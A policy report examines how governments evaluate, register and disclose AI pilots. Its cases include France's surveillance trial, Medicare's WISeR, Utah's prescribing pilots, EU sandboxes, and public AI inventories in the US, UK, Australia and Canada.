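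The number of alerts in Cannes was unmanageable. Over the 13 days of the film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts, or about two a minute, day and night, for the one officer on duty. Officers never processed about 11,600 of them, and none of the rest required intervention. The city got better results later in the year, after switching to lower cameras and raising the alert thresholds.

Thresholds make the false-alarm rates hard to interpret. RATP set the software to report a crowd movement only above a high speed, and got no such alerts during the Olympics. Evaluators can tell whether this setting is sensible only if they know how many real events the software missed, and the committee mostly did not know. It had asked several times for people to watch a sample of the same footage without the software, but only some operators did so, and only occasionally. It had also wanted staff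 to leave bags unattended or walk into closed areas to test whether the software detected them. Neither check would have cost much compared with equipping hundreds of cameras.

There was no comparison group either, so the committee asked how often the software had led to an intervention that would not otherwise have happened. It attributed one such intervention to the software at the Paris police, seven at SNCF and a few at RATP. In Cannes, officers checked an alert about a weapon and found a blunt sword that someone had won at a funfair. The Paris police counted 55 of its alerts during the Paralympics as useful and said they led the control room to act. The counts differ partly because an officer can act on an alert about something that colleagues on the spot would have dealt with anyway.

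The committee nevertheless described the software's usefulness as "limited but real". It argued that counting interventions understates the benefit, since an alert can also help an operator rule out a danger or decide where to send staff. It also found that the software was less useful during the Games, for which Parliament had authorised the trial, than at ordinary events, because so many police were already there.

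### Whether the evaluation governed the decision

The committee did not recommend stopping or continuing, which it regarded as a political choice outside its remit. It did warn that a trial of so few products at such unusual events could not support any general conclusion about AI in video surveillance. Parliament then dealt with the trial three times in about 18 months:

- In March 2025 it voted for an extension as part of a bill on transport security. The constitutional court struck the extension out on 24 April because it was unrelated to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology, recalled in a later submission to the court. The trial's authorisation had already expired on 31 March.
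- In February 2026 it revived the trial until 31 December 2027 in a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The final text, adopted by the Sénat, the upper house, requires a second committee report by 30 September 2027.
- In the summer of 2026 it extended the trial again, this time to 2030, in a public order law known as RIPOST.

According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), RIPOST also allows police to use the software beyond events, around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. A ministerial order will list these sites. An authorisation can last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat continues. The group is a committed opponent, but the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) confirms that the law prolongs the trial and widens its scope.

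Parliament arguably took the evaluation seriously, at least at first. A summary by the Sénat concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and favoured more testing. A deputy who supported the extension told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that preparation time had been too short in 2024, as the evaluators had also found. The February 2026 law required the evaluation committee to have an independent chair, where previously only a decree had done so. It also made civil liberties and ethics part of operators' training, an issue the evaluation committee had raised.

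The RIPOST extension is much harder to defend on these grounds. Parliament passed it more than a year before the second report was due, and extended the software to permanent sites after the committee had warned against generalising from events. The same deputy had said that an experiment should not go on forever. Green deputies in the Assemblée nationale had proposed an amendment to resume the trial only from September 2029 to March 2030, around the Winter Games that supposedly justified it, but the final text did not adopt those dates. Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's human rights commission, noted that neither the parliamentary reports nor the committee had found that the software contributed significantly to security in 2024.

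The evaluation therefore influenced the terms of the trial but did not determine whether it continued. Parliament's treatment of the inconclusive result is also troubling, because an agency that wants to keep its system has little reason to measure it well if an inconclusive evaluation leads to an extension. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, which contributed to the patchy evidence that then became an argument for continuing the trial.

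The expiry date had more effect than the evaluation. It left the trial without a legal basis for over ten months, but only because the court enforced a rule about amendments.

### Medicare's WISeR model

A permanent US law requires the government to evaluate trials in Medicare, its health insurance programme for older and disabled people. One such trial, WISeR, uses AI in prior authorisation, the process of deciding in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. It covers selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. According to terms published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the trial started on 1 January 2026 and will last six years. CMS justifies the trial with an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of US healthcare spending.

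Technology companies process the requests, but only clinicians can refuse them. The companies earn a share of the Medicare spending they prevent, which makes an outside check on wrongful refusals especially important.

Section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which Congress added in 2010, requires the health secretary to evaluate every model of this kind. The evaluation has to cover both spending and the quality of care, including outcomes for patients. The secretary must publish the results in a timely fashion, but the law sets no deadline. To expand a model nationwide, the secretary needs to meet three conditions:

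- The expansion should reduce spending without reducing quality, or improve quality without increasing spending.
- Medicare's chief actuary has to certify that it would not increase net spending.
- It must not deny or limit the benefits that patients are entitled to.

Only a handful of roughly 50 models met these conditions in the programme's first decade. The condition on benefits is the most relevant one for WISeR, because the trial is designed to stop some payments. CMS could argue that a correct refusal takes no benefit from the patient, since Medicare's rules do not cover the care. That argument would not apply to wrong refusals, so the evaluators will need to find out how many there were.

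The evaluators of WISeR have better data than those of most AI pilots. Medicare has payment records from before the trial and from states outside it, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* has already used the records for 2019 to 2025 to analyse earlier spending in the six trial states. The companies must also report data for the evaluation, according to the National Law Review. Payment records are less useful for counting wrongful refusals, because if a patient gives up after a refusal, the records may not show it until the patient becomes more ill.

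Evaluators have looked for such harm before. In its notice announcing WISeR (Federal Register, 2025), CMS cited an evaluation of prior authorisation for regular ambulance journeys. The evaluators examined outcomes including death, and CMS took the findings as reassurance that refusals had not harmed patients. The evidence is relevant, but refusing an ambulance journey is different from refusing treatment, and the ambulance programme did not pay technology companies a share of the savings.

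Much of what the public has learned about WISeR in practice comes from outside the formal evaluation. The digital rights group EFF made a freedom-of-information request for contracts, audits and any tests of the software's accuracy or bias. It reported that the records it obtained described long delays, technical failures and inappropriate denials. Hospitals gave Congress data showing longer waits, according to BHM's *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization*, which summarizes a Fierce Healthcare article.

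Both groups have reasons to emphasise problems, since EFF campaigns on such issues and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay. Some of the delays may also have been temporary. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS gave 5 January, four days after the trial began, as the target for opening the online portals, and promised corrective action if problems arose. CMS could show whether the problems lasted by publishing regular figures on waiting times, refusals and successful appeals, without waiting for the full evaluation.

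Congress had tried to intervene but had not stopped the trial by early 2026. KFF reports that the House Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 to prohibit spending on WISeR, but that Congress left the ban out of the spending act that became law in February 2026. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes another possible route, opened up by a decision from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. This is probably the Congressional Review Act, which lets both houses overturn an agency's rule by simple majority, though the president can veto the result.

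### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, a pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes safeguards that depend on how many patients the system has already treated. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications.

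Loosening supervision in steps is sensible, but it matters how much each step can prove. Suppose doctors find no errors in the first n cases. The highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A perfect record over 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and a perfect record over 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne cream, but if Utah applies the same thresholds to riskier medicines, they would be too high for a drug that can be fatal in combination with another.

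The weekly sample has to catch any later deterioration, for instance after the company updates its model. If doctors checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% were wrong, they would have only an 18% chance of seeing an error in any week. A doctor who sees the system's choice first may also approve it too readily, so it would be better for some doctors to choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice.

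Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an office that can agree to relax rules for companies testing AI. The office must report each year to a legislative committee on the programme's findings and outcomes, and recommend legislation. The act does not list what the office must report for each pilot, such as how many prescriptions doctors rejected. For the acne pilot, that number would be the most informative result, and doctors have to produce it anyway.

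### Sandboxes and real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates tests in many fields. It provides for regulatory sandboxes run by national authorities and, separately, for tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the deadline to 2 August 2027. The rules on real-world testing began to apply on 2 August 2026.

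When a company or public body leaves a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what it did, the results and the lessons. The developer can use this report as evidence that its system complies with the Act. The European Commission and the board of national regulators may read the report only if the developer agrees, and it may be made public only if both the developer and the authority agree. However, national authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or summaries of those reports, starting one year after a sandbox opens. For a sandbox that opens at the new deadline, the first would be due in August 2028.

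Developers can test many high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, including systems that help decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. The developer must send a test plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the developer can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

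The developer also has to register the test in an EU database, but only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities can see the entry unless the developer agrees to make it public. Even a public entry would contain little about whether the system worked, because it covers who is testing the system, what the system is for, the main features of the plan, and whether the test was suspended or ended early. The developer reports the final outcomes to the authority, but the Act does not require either of them to publish them.

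Confidentiality may make a company more willing to show a regulator its failures, because competitors cannot read about them. This argument for confidentiality is much weaker when the developer is a public body or when a welfare office tests the system on its own clients. Participants in such a test have given up some of their privacy to produce the results, and taxpayers may have paid for the test.

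The French trial might not have come under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The French committee thought the software probably qualified for the exception for systems that improve the result of a completed human activity. That is a strained reading, since the software was meant to draw attention to images that nobody had yet looked at. If regulators accepted it, similar systems could avoid the Act's controls on testing just because a person checks the alerts.

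### Independence, publication and the power to stop

| Trial | Who evaluates it | What has to be disclosed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| French video surveillance | A committee with an independent chair and members, which also included users | A full report to Parliament | Parliament, by letting the authorisation expire |
| WISeR | The health secretary, through CMS | Evaluation results, with no fixed date | The health secretary, or Congress by passing a law |
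| Utah prescribing | Doctors review prescriptions, and the state's AI office reports on the programme | A yearly report to a legislative committee | The state, which gave permission |
| EU sandboxes | The national authority that runs the sandbox | Annual reports; exit reports only by agreement | The national authority |
| EU real-world tests | The developer, under the authority's supervision | Nothing about individual results | The national authority, or the developer |

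France had the most independent evaluators, but they depended on the police and transport companies for nearly all their data. CMS has much better data on WISeR but is evaluating its own programme. Its chief actuary separately checks spending, but no equivalent official has to certify that patients came to no harm. Access to raw data is probably at least as valuable to an overseer as an independent chair.

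The rules on stopping a trial differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts. The French trial would end on its expiry date, so its supporters had to win a vote to keep it going. WISeR will run until the end of 2031 by default, and its opponents in Congress need a majority and probably the president's signature to end it sooner. The law requires the secretary to change or end a model that is not expected to save money or improve care, but it prevents the courts from reviewing that decision. An EU authority can act fastest because it can suspend a dangerous test without waiting for an evaluation or a vote.

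The French committee had no power to stop the trial it evaluated. That is defensible because elected politicians ought to decide questions such as how much surveillance a society should accept. Under the other arrangements, the body that evaluates a trial or oversees its evaluation can generally stop it, but may be reluctant to admit failure because it also runs the trial or gave permission for it. Only the Medicare law makes expansion depend on what the trial achieved. The French parliament, for example, extended its trial to new kinds of places before the committee had delivered its second report.

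## Public registers and inventories: what they record about pilots

Most AI pilots have no dedicated law requiring an evaluation. A legislator who wants to know what agencies are trying out will usually have to start with a public register, which lists and briefly describes a government's AI systems. US federal agencies publish such a list every year. They also follow separate rules on AI risk, which exempt many pilots.

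### The exemption for pilots in US federal rules

The rules are in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. They are strictest for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers. An agency can decide that its own system is an exception, but an official has to put the reasons in writing.

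Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency has to test it and complete an impact assessment. A colleague who did not help develop the system has to review the assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency has to monitor it, train its operators, make sure people can intervene, offer a human review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system.

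Pilots are exempt from all of these practices on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

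There is a good case for exempting pilots. An agency cannot know how a system performs in real work until it tries it, and requiring a full assessment for a three-week test with ten caseworkers might discourage it from testing at all. The practices still apply before deployment, so the pilot can supply the evidence they require.

The conditions are loose, though. OMB doesn't limit how many people a pilot can involve or how many months it can last, and the official who certifies a pilot also has the job of promoting AI in the agency. The opt-out is for people who "interact" with the AI, but a benefit claimant whose file goes through a fraud model may not interact with it in any ordinary sense, or even know it exists.

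The exemption also lets an agency delay its impact assessment until the pilot is over, when it may be too late to collect figures on the old way of working. In the assessment, the agency has to state the expected benefit, support it with specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and compare it with the existing process. Doing this before the pilot would give evaluators success criteria and the beginnings of a baseline.

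Agencies have to disclose less about pilots than about other exceptions to the rules. To skip a required practice for a deployed system, an agency's chief AI officer has to justify a waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver, but OMB doesn't require it to publish anything when the officer certifies a pilot. A member of Congress can look up why an agency waived the right of appeal for a system in regular use, but has to ask the agency about a pilot that offers no appeal.

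### What agencies enter in the US inventory

Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish an AI use case inventory at least once a year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) divides uses into four stages: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. The template has 23 general fields and nine safeguard fields that apply only to fully deployed high-impact uses.

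| Subject | What the agency enters | What a reader learns about a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | ID, name, agency, bureau, contact email, whether to withhold the entry from the public | Whom to ask about it |
| Status | Stage, whether it is high-impact, date it became operational or the pilot started | That it is a pilot, and since when |
| Purpose | Topic, type of AI, problem to solve, expected benefits, what the system produces | What the agency hopes for |
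| Origin | Vendor or in-house, security authorisation | Who built it |
| Data | Data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate the model; link to any open data; whether it involves personal information; link to the privacy assessment; demographic variables used | What data the agency used, but not how well the system did |
| Code | Whether there is custom code, link to any open-source code | Sometimes, how it works |
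| Safeguards | Testing, impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safe, appeals, feedback | Nothing, because agencies need not answer for pilots |

The federal inventory has no field for measured results. In the Colorado trial, a system that drafted questions for benefits claimants saved four seconds per draft. If a federal agency had run that trial, then whether the system saved four seconds or 40 minutes, the inventory entry would have listed only the benefits the agency expected, such as faster and better questions.

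The template also has no field for the number of users or people affected, the cost, the date a pilot ended or the reason for retiring a system. An agency has to list a retired use in one more inventory and can then leave it out. OMB defines a retired use as one that appeared in the previous year's inventory, so a pilot that starts in February and ends in October may never appear.

Many trials of office assistants also have no entry of their own. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and transcribing meetings, as long as they are not high-impact. This is sensible, because agencies would otherwise have to describe the same few products thousands of times. But an agency that gave Copilot to 20,000 staff, as the British government did, might only have to confirm that it uses AI for drafting. Some agencies still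 list such tools individually, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counted 102 entries involving a version of Copilot.

Agencies can withhold an entry from the public if another law or policy protects the information, but they are supposed to remove only the protected details and publish the rest. OMB bars agencies from withholding information to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment, so they could not withhold a failed pilot's results on those grounds. However, the template has no field for results, so the rule does little to get them published.

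### The 2025 totals

The inventories for 2025 contain 3,611 uses, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a rebuilt version of OMB's data file, gives the number at each stage:

| Stage | Uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| Not given | 338 | 9% |

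*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) reports that nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a stated stage are in pilot or pre-deployment. The figure is correct, but pilots make up less than a quarter of that group. The rest are still being developed or bought.

News outlets disagreed about how fast federal use had grown. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* has the figure in its title, while Government Executive reported 105%. Both used the same total for 2025 but compared it with different totals for 2024:

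- 3,611 ÷ 2,133 = 1.69, or growth of about 70%
- 3,611 ÷ 1,757 = 2.055, or growth of about 105%

The lower base comes from a copy of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) saved on 17 December 2024, one day after the deadline, when 37 agencies had reported. By 23 January 2025, the departments of Justice, Education and Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration had also reported, bringing the total to 41. Their 376 uses account for the entire difference, so the 70% figure is the right one for reported uses.

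Even 70% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which a spokeswoman told FedScoop was mostly because the agency had started including research and development projects. Without NASA, the total grew by 51%. Some of that growth may also come from better reporting, since OMB had clarified its instructions and nine agencies reported for the first time.

### Inconsistent labels and missing answers

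Agencies differ in how they apply the high-impact label, which determines whether the safeguards apply. They judged that 110 uses in categories OMB presumes to be high-impact did not meet the definition. Many argued that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this is hard to judge when a system informs a human decision, and that asking whether AI is part of the process at all would be much easier.

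Brookings found that two immigration agencies in the same department interpreted the definition of "high-impact" differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement judged that its AI uses were not high-impact if their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled similar uses high-impact, while noting that officers did not rely on the output alone. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one labelled it high-impact.

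The change of president had less effect on the labels than these examples might suggest. The Biden-era label covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, which sounds broader than the new label's requirement that AI be the principal basis for the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years and found that 85% of those with the old label also got the new one. Agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight.

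Many agencies left required questions about safeguards unanswered. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. It counted "in progress" as a missing answer. The figure fairly describes what the public could find out, but agencies had to publish their inventories in January 2026, before the April deadline for putting the safeguards in place. FedScoop reported that several agencies revised their entries around that deadline, with some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label.

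AI Analytics reports that only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses have an established appeal process, and that agencies left the question blank for about 71%. Many of these blanks are not failures to comply, because the 445 include pilots and systems in development, for which agencies did not have to answer.

Some information has also disappeared between editions. Friedler pointed out that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of all high-impact uses, described its risk management in more detail in 2024. The department may still be taking the same precautions, but the public can no longer see them.

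Pilots are also hard to follow from one year to the next. Each use is supposed to keep a unique ID so that readers can trace it even if the agency renames it. But OMB's instructions let agencies delete the ID column from the public version, and several agencies, including the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, published no IDs for 2025. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, which misses any pilot the agency renamed when deploying it.

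The inventories used to be worse. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of 20 agencies had given complete information on every use. Some entries omitted the stage, so readers could not tell a pilot from a plan. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. GAO told 15 agencies to correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security offered its next inventory as proof that it had done so, but GAO still found gaps.

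### Britain's transparency records

The UK publishes a separate record for each tool under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard was voluntary when it started in 2021, and hardly any public bodies used it. The government made records compulsory for departments in February 2024. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. There had been 33 that January.

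The total had reached 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. By then the government had met a commitment to publish records for all in-scope tools that departments had identified by March 2025. That commitment excluded the many public bodies attached to departments and depended on departments knowing which tools they had. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* gives an undated count of 136 records from 73 bodies.

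The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool in the "Beta/Pilot" or "Production" phase if it interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. Records for earlier phases are optional. *How is AI being used in UK government?*, a list by the law firm Burges Salmon, includes a Foreign Office pilot that suggests guidance and services for British people abroad.

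An outsider can learn from the records roughly who is using a pilot and why. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator*, for example, describes a tool that drafts assessments of where a government scheme might be open to fraud. It explains that experts review and amend the drafts, and that only a few groups have access while the team improves the tool. An outsider could use these details to ask how often the experts had to correct the tool.

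The UK keeps better track than the United States of tools that public bodies have dropped. When a body retires a tool, it must change the phase on the tool's record to "Retired", and the record stays online. The UK policy does not require the body to explain why it dropped the tool. The policy also applies to tools that public bodies are "currently using" and sets no deadline for publishing a record after a pilot begins, so a team could finish a short pilot before publishing a record.

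The standard also leaves out most office software. For example, the policy does not require a record when civil servants use Copilot to summarise meetings, because this use neither influences a significant decision nor involves the public. As a result, registers in both countries contain little about the kind of tool covered by most of the published survey evidence. That may be right for a register meant to protect the public from harmful decisions, but an overseer interested in value for money will need other sources.

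Ministers sometimes present the standard as covering more than it does. In February 2026 the digital minister, Ian Murray, was asked whether his department kept or planned a register of AI systems across government. He pointed to the transparency records and acknowledged that they cover tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. An MP who skimmed the reply could easily assume the repository lists every AI system in government.

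The government has started to examine whether the records work. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes a March 2026 analysis of how far the records increase public understanding of algorithmic tools and trust in the government's use of them. Understanding is a good measure, but trust is a doubtful one because an accurate record of a badly designed tool ought to make people trust the tool less.

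### Australia's statements and Canada's register

Australia requires most federal bodies to publish a general statement about their use of AI, but not to list every system. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched the websites of 173 bodies in November 2025. They found statements for 101 and none for the other 72, more than a year after the government introduced the policy. They may have missed a few, because they counted only documents with a title such as "AI Transparency Statement" and stopped looking if a website's own search found nothing.

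The researchers sorted all 2,923 sentences in the statements into ten categories, which they based on the official requirements and adjusted to fit what agencies had written. None of the categories covers measured results. These are some of the shares of statements with at least one passage on a subject:

| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 100% |
| Monitoring | 92% |
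| Effect on the public | 74% |
| What the agency means by AI | 41% |

Agencies wrote far more about compliance than about anything else, with an average of eight passages per statement, compared with fewer than two on effects on the public. The typical statement is about 500 words long and has to cover everything the agency does with AI, which leaves little room for any one pilot. Some agencies do mention specific pilots. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, for example, disclosed that it was trying a public chatbot in a test for the census.

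Agencies could cover a subject without explaining it. Agencies that deal with vulnerable people commonly promised that a human makes the final decision. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, wrote that it does not use AI to process claims. But Pan and colleagues found that the statements generally did not describe how staff check the AI's output or how often they overrule it. Frequent overruling in a pilot would suggest either that the system is poor or that staff are checking it carefully, and a rate near zero could mean that they accept whatever it produces.

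The missing definitions matter too, because agencies generally left out systems that follow fixed rules. The Australian Taxation Office explained that it does not regard rules-based analytics as AI. Pan and colleagues object that an agency can derive rules from data and then freeze them, leaving a system that has the flaws of a trained model but no longer counts as one. The exclusion would probably also have covered Robodebt, the Australian scheme that generated false welfare debts by applying a simple calculation to averaged incomes.

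Under the Australian approach, a legislator can quickly learn an agency's general policy from its short statement, but the statement is a poor way to find a pilot. Some small agencies rely on a larger department's computer systems and refer readers to that department's policies, so a reader may need to combine two statements to work out what one agency does.

Canada's federal AI register, like the US list, records individual systems. Canada published the first version in November 2025, with more than 400 systems in 42 institutions.

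### What suppliers disclose about their own systems

An agency can record only what it knows in a register, and for many systems it depends on the supplier for that information. Brookings found that contractors had helped build 72% of the deployed US systems for which agencies gave details. If a supplier does not disclose how well its product works, the agency may have no figures to publish until it has run its own pilot.

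The GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly state and local US governments, wrote a standard form for AI suppliers called the AI FactSheet. The form has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and bias, and the coalition keeps a registry of completed forms. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 of them. Two researchers independently scored each form on several subjects, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantial disclosure), then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

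Suppliers were best at describing what their products are for, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks for this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images" and no description of what the images showed.

Performance matters most to anyone planning a pilot, but 21 forms contained no results. In 18 of them, the supplier mentioned a performance measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Suppliers that gave numbers rarely explained how they had obtained them. One reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", which an agency cannot interpret without knowing what questions the supplier asked in its tests. No supplier reported results on a public dataset, so agencies could not compare products.

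The interviews help explain the gaps. Many agencies wanted to use the form as evidence for a purchasing decision, while suppliers often saw it as advertising. One supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. When asked on the form about performance, several suppliers instead reported benefits to the customer, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time needed to write reports. Suppliers also worried about giving information to competitors, since the registry is public and searchable.

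Some interviewees instead valued the form because they could use vague answers as a starting point for further questions. One official found that a supplier was more open once it understood that nobody was trying to catch it out. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that such forms work better to start a conversation than as an assessment. The researchers partnered with the coalition, which may have made them more sympathetic to its form, but the scores they gave were unfavourable.

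The suppliers in the study volunteered to fill in the form, so they were probably more open than average. Most still gave agencies too little information to judge whether their products work. This makes pilot results more valuable, because an agency that publishes its own error rates gives other agencies evidence they may not get from the supplier.

### Using a register to ask better questions

Suppose the US inventory for 2025 lists a high-impact pilot that looks for fraud in benefit claims and began in March 2024. A senator's staff can see which agency runs it, who supplied the software and what the agency hopes to gain. They can also work out that the pilot had run for 21 months by the December reporting deadline, long enough to question whether it still qualifies as limited in duration. They cannot see how many claimants the pilot flagged or how many of those flags were wrong.

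The entry is still useful because the staff can use it to request the chief AI officer's certification, the reasons for any safeguards the agency left out, and any evaluation that exists. It is harder for an agency to be vague about a named pilot with a start date than about its AI trials in general, where it can answer with a few encouraging examples.

If the pilot leads to deployment, the agency must answer the nine questions on safeguards for the first time. Only one requires a written answer, and the rest are multiple choice. An agency can truthfully report that it tested a system before deploying it even if the results were poor. Amsterdam, for example, tested its welfare model thoroughly and found that it was biased and hardly better than the old process. An overseer would need to ask for the test results as well as check that a test took place.

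A register is even less useful for judging pilots as a group. A success rate can't be calculated by counting the 314 retired uses as failures, because they include old systems and abandoned development projects as well as pilots, and a good pilot can end because the agency replaces the tool with a better one. To find out how many of the 314 were pilots, researchers would have to look up each one in the 2024 inventory, and for agencies without IDs they could only match names.

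A missing entry proves little, since the pilot could be classified, too short to appear, or covered by a collective entry for office software. The omission can still be worth pursuing when a press release or contract notice has already made the pilot public, because the agency then has to explain why it left the pilot out.

Retired pilots are the most urgent for a legislator to follow up. If the agency marks the benefit-fraud pilot as retired in its next inventory, the entry will not include a reason, and the agency can drop the pilot from the list the year after.

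## What happens after a pilot: scaled, continued or dropped

In January 2025, freedom-of-information requests revealed that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had dropped at least six AI prototypes. Six months earlier, it had presented two of them, A-cubed and Aigent, as successes in its annual report. The department kept using a fraud-detection model it had first tried in 2021, but the public did not learn until late 2025 how little money the model had saved.

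### A-cubed and Aigent

A-cubed was meant to give work coaches, who help jobcentre claimants find work, quick access to advice. Aigent summarised evidence for decision letters about personal independence payment, a disability benefit, so that people could get their money sooner. *AI use for welfare system in doubt as scale of DWP setbacks* (Toth, 2025) reported that the dropped prototypes also included tools for staff training and communications. Big Issue had earlier reported the department's claim that the searches A-cubed was meant to speed up could take hours.

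The department praised both tools in its *DWP annual report and accounts 2023 to 2024* (2024), which went to Parliament in July 2024. That praise may have been accurate, since a prototype that works can still cost too much or be a worse option than a product the department can buy. But an MP who read in July that A-cubed had been a success would have expected to see it in jobcentres. Nobody told Parliament that this expectation was wrong until the requests revealed it.

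A government spokesperson told Toth that proofs of concept are deliberately short, that some will not last, and that officials can use what they learn from them later. Most of this is sensible. If a department builds ten prototypes for £100,000 each and one becomes a tool that saves £3 million, the £1 million is well spent even if the department drops the other nine. Continuing all ten would leave it maintaining nine tools of little use. Unless a department chooses its ideas unusually well, it is ignoring its results if it never drops a pilot.

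The spokesperson commented on all the projects together and gave no reason for ending any particular one. Other agencies would learn something different from each possible reason. If A-cubed gave work coaches outdated guidance, anyone building a similar search tool should test for that. If it worked but was expensive to run, a cheaper model might make it viable within a year. If lawyers objected to the use of claimants' data, their objection might also apply to Whitemail, a tool the department kept, which scans claimants' letters for signs that the writer is vulnerable. If the team lost its funding, the decision is not evidence about the tool.

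The lessons also may not have spread far within the department. In October 2026, the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* credited the department with piloting new ideas before scaling them, but found that it had more to do to share learning across the organisation.

### Other endings

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was more open about its own closures. In a letter to a House of Commons committee, the digital minister, Ian Murray, named four AI pilots that the department had closed, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). They were Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates; Redbox, which helped officials prepare briefings; Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice; and Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists. Murray said that widely available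 products had overtaken several of them and that the teams could now work on problems in areas such as social housing and education.

This explanation is thin because Murray did not specify which of the four pilots had been overtaken, and the claim is more plausible for a briefing assistant than for a tool for pharmacists. He wrote that the pilots had "successfully showed" how AI can improve efficiency, but Global Government Forum's account of the letter includes no measurements. Still, the minister told the committee about the closures, so it can ask about each tool by name. Murray also promised to share the findings through the government's AI Knowledge Hub.

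In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 72 AI uses as retired in its 2025 inventory, nearly a quarter of the federal total. The inventory doesn't include reasons, so Congress cannot tell which of the 72 were failed pilots. The department can also leave them all out next year. It could write a one-sentence reason for each in a few hours, and Congress would learn far more from those than from the total.

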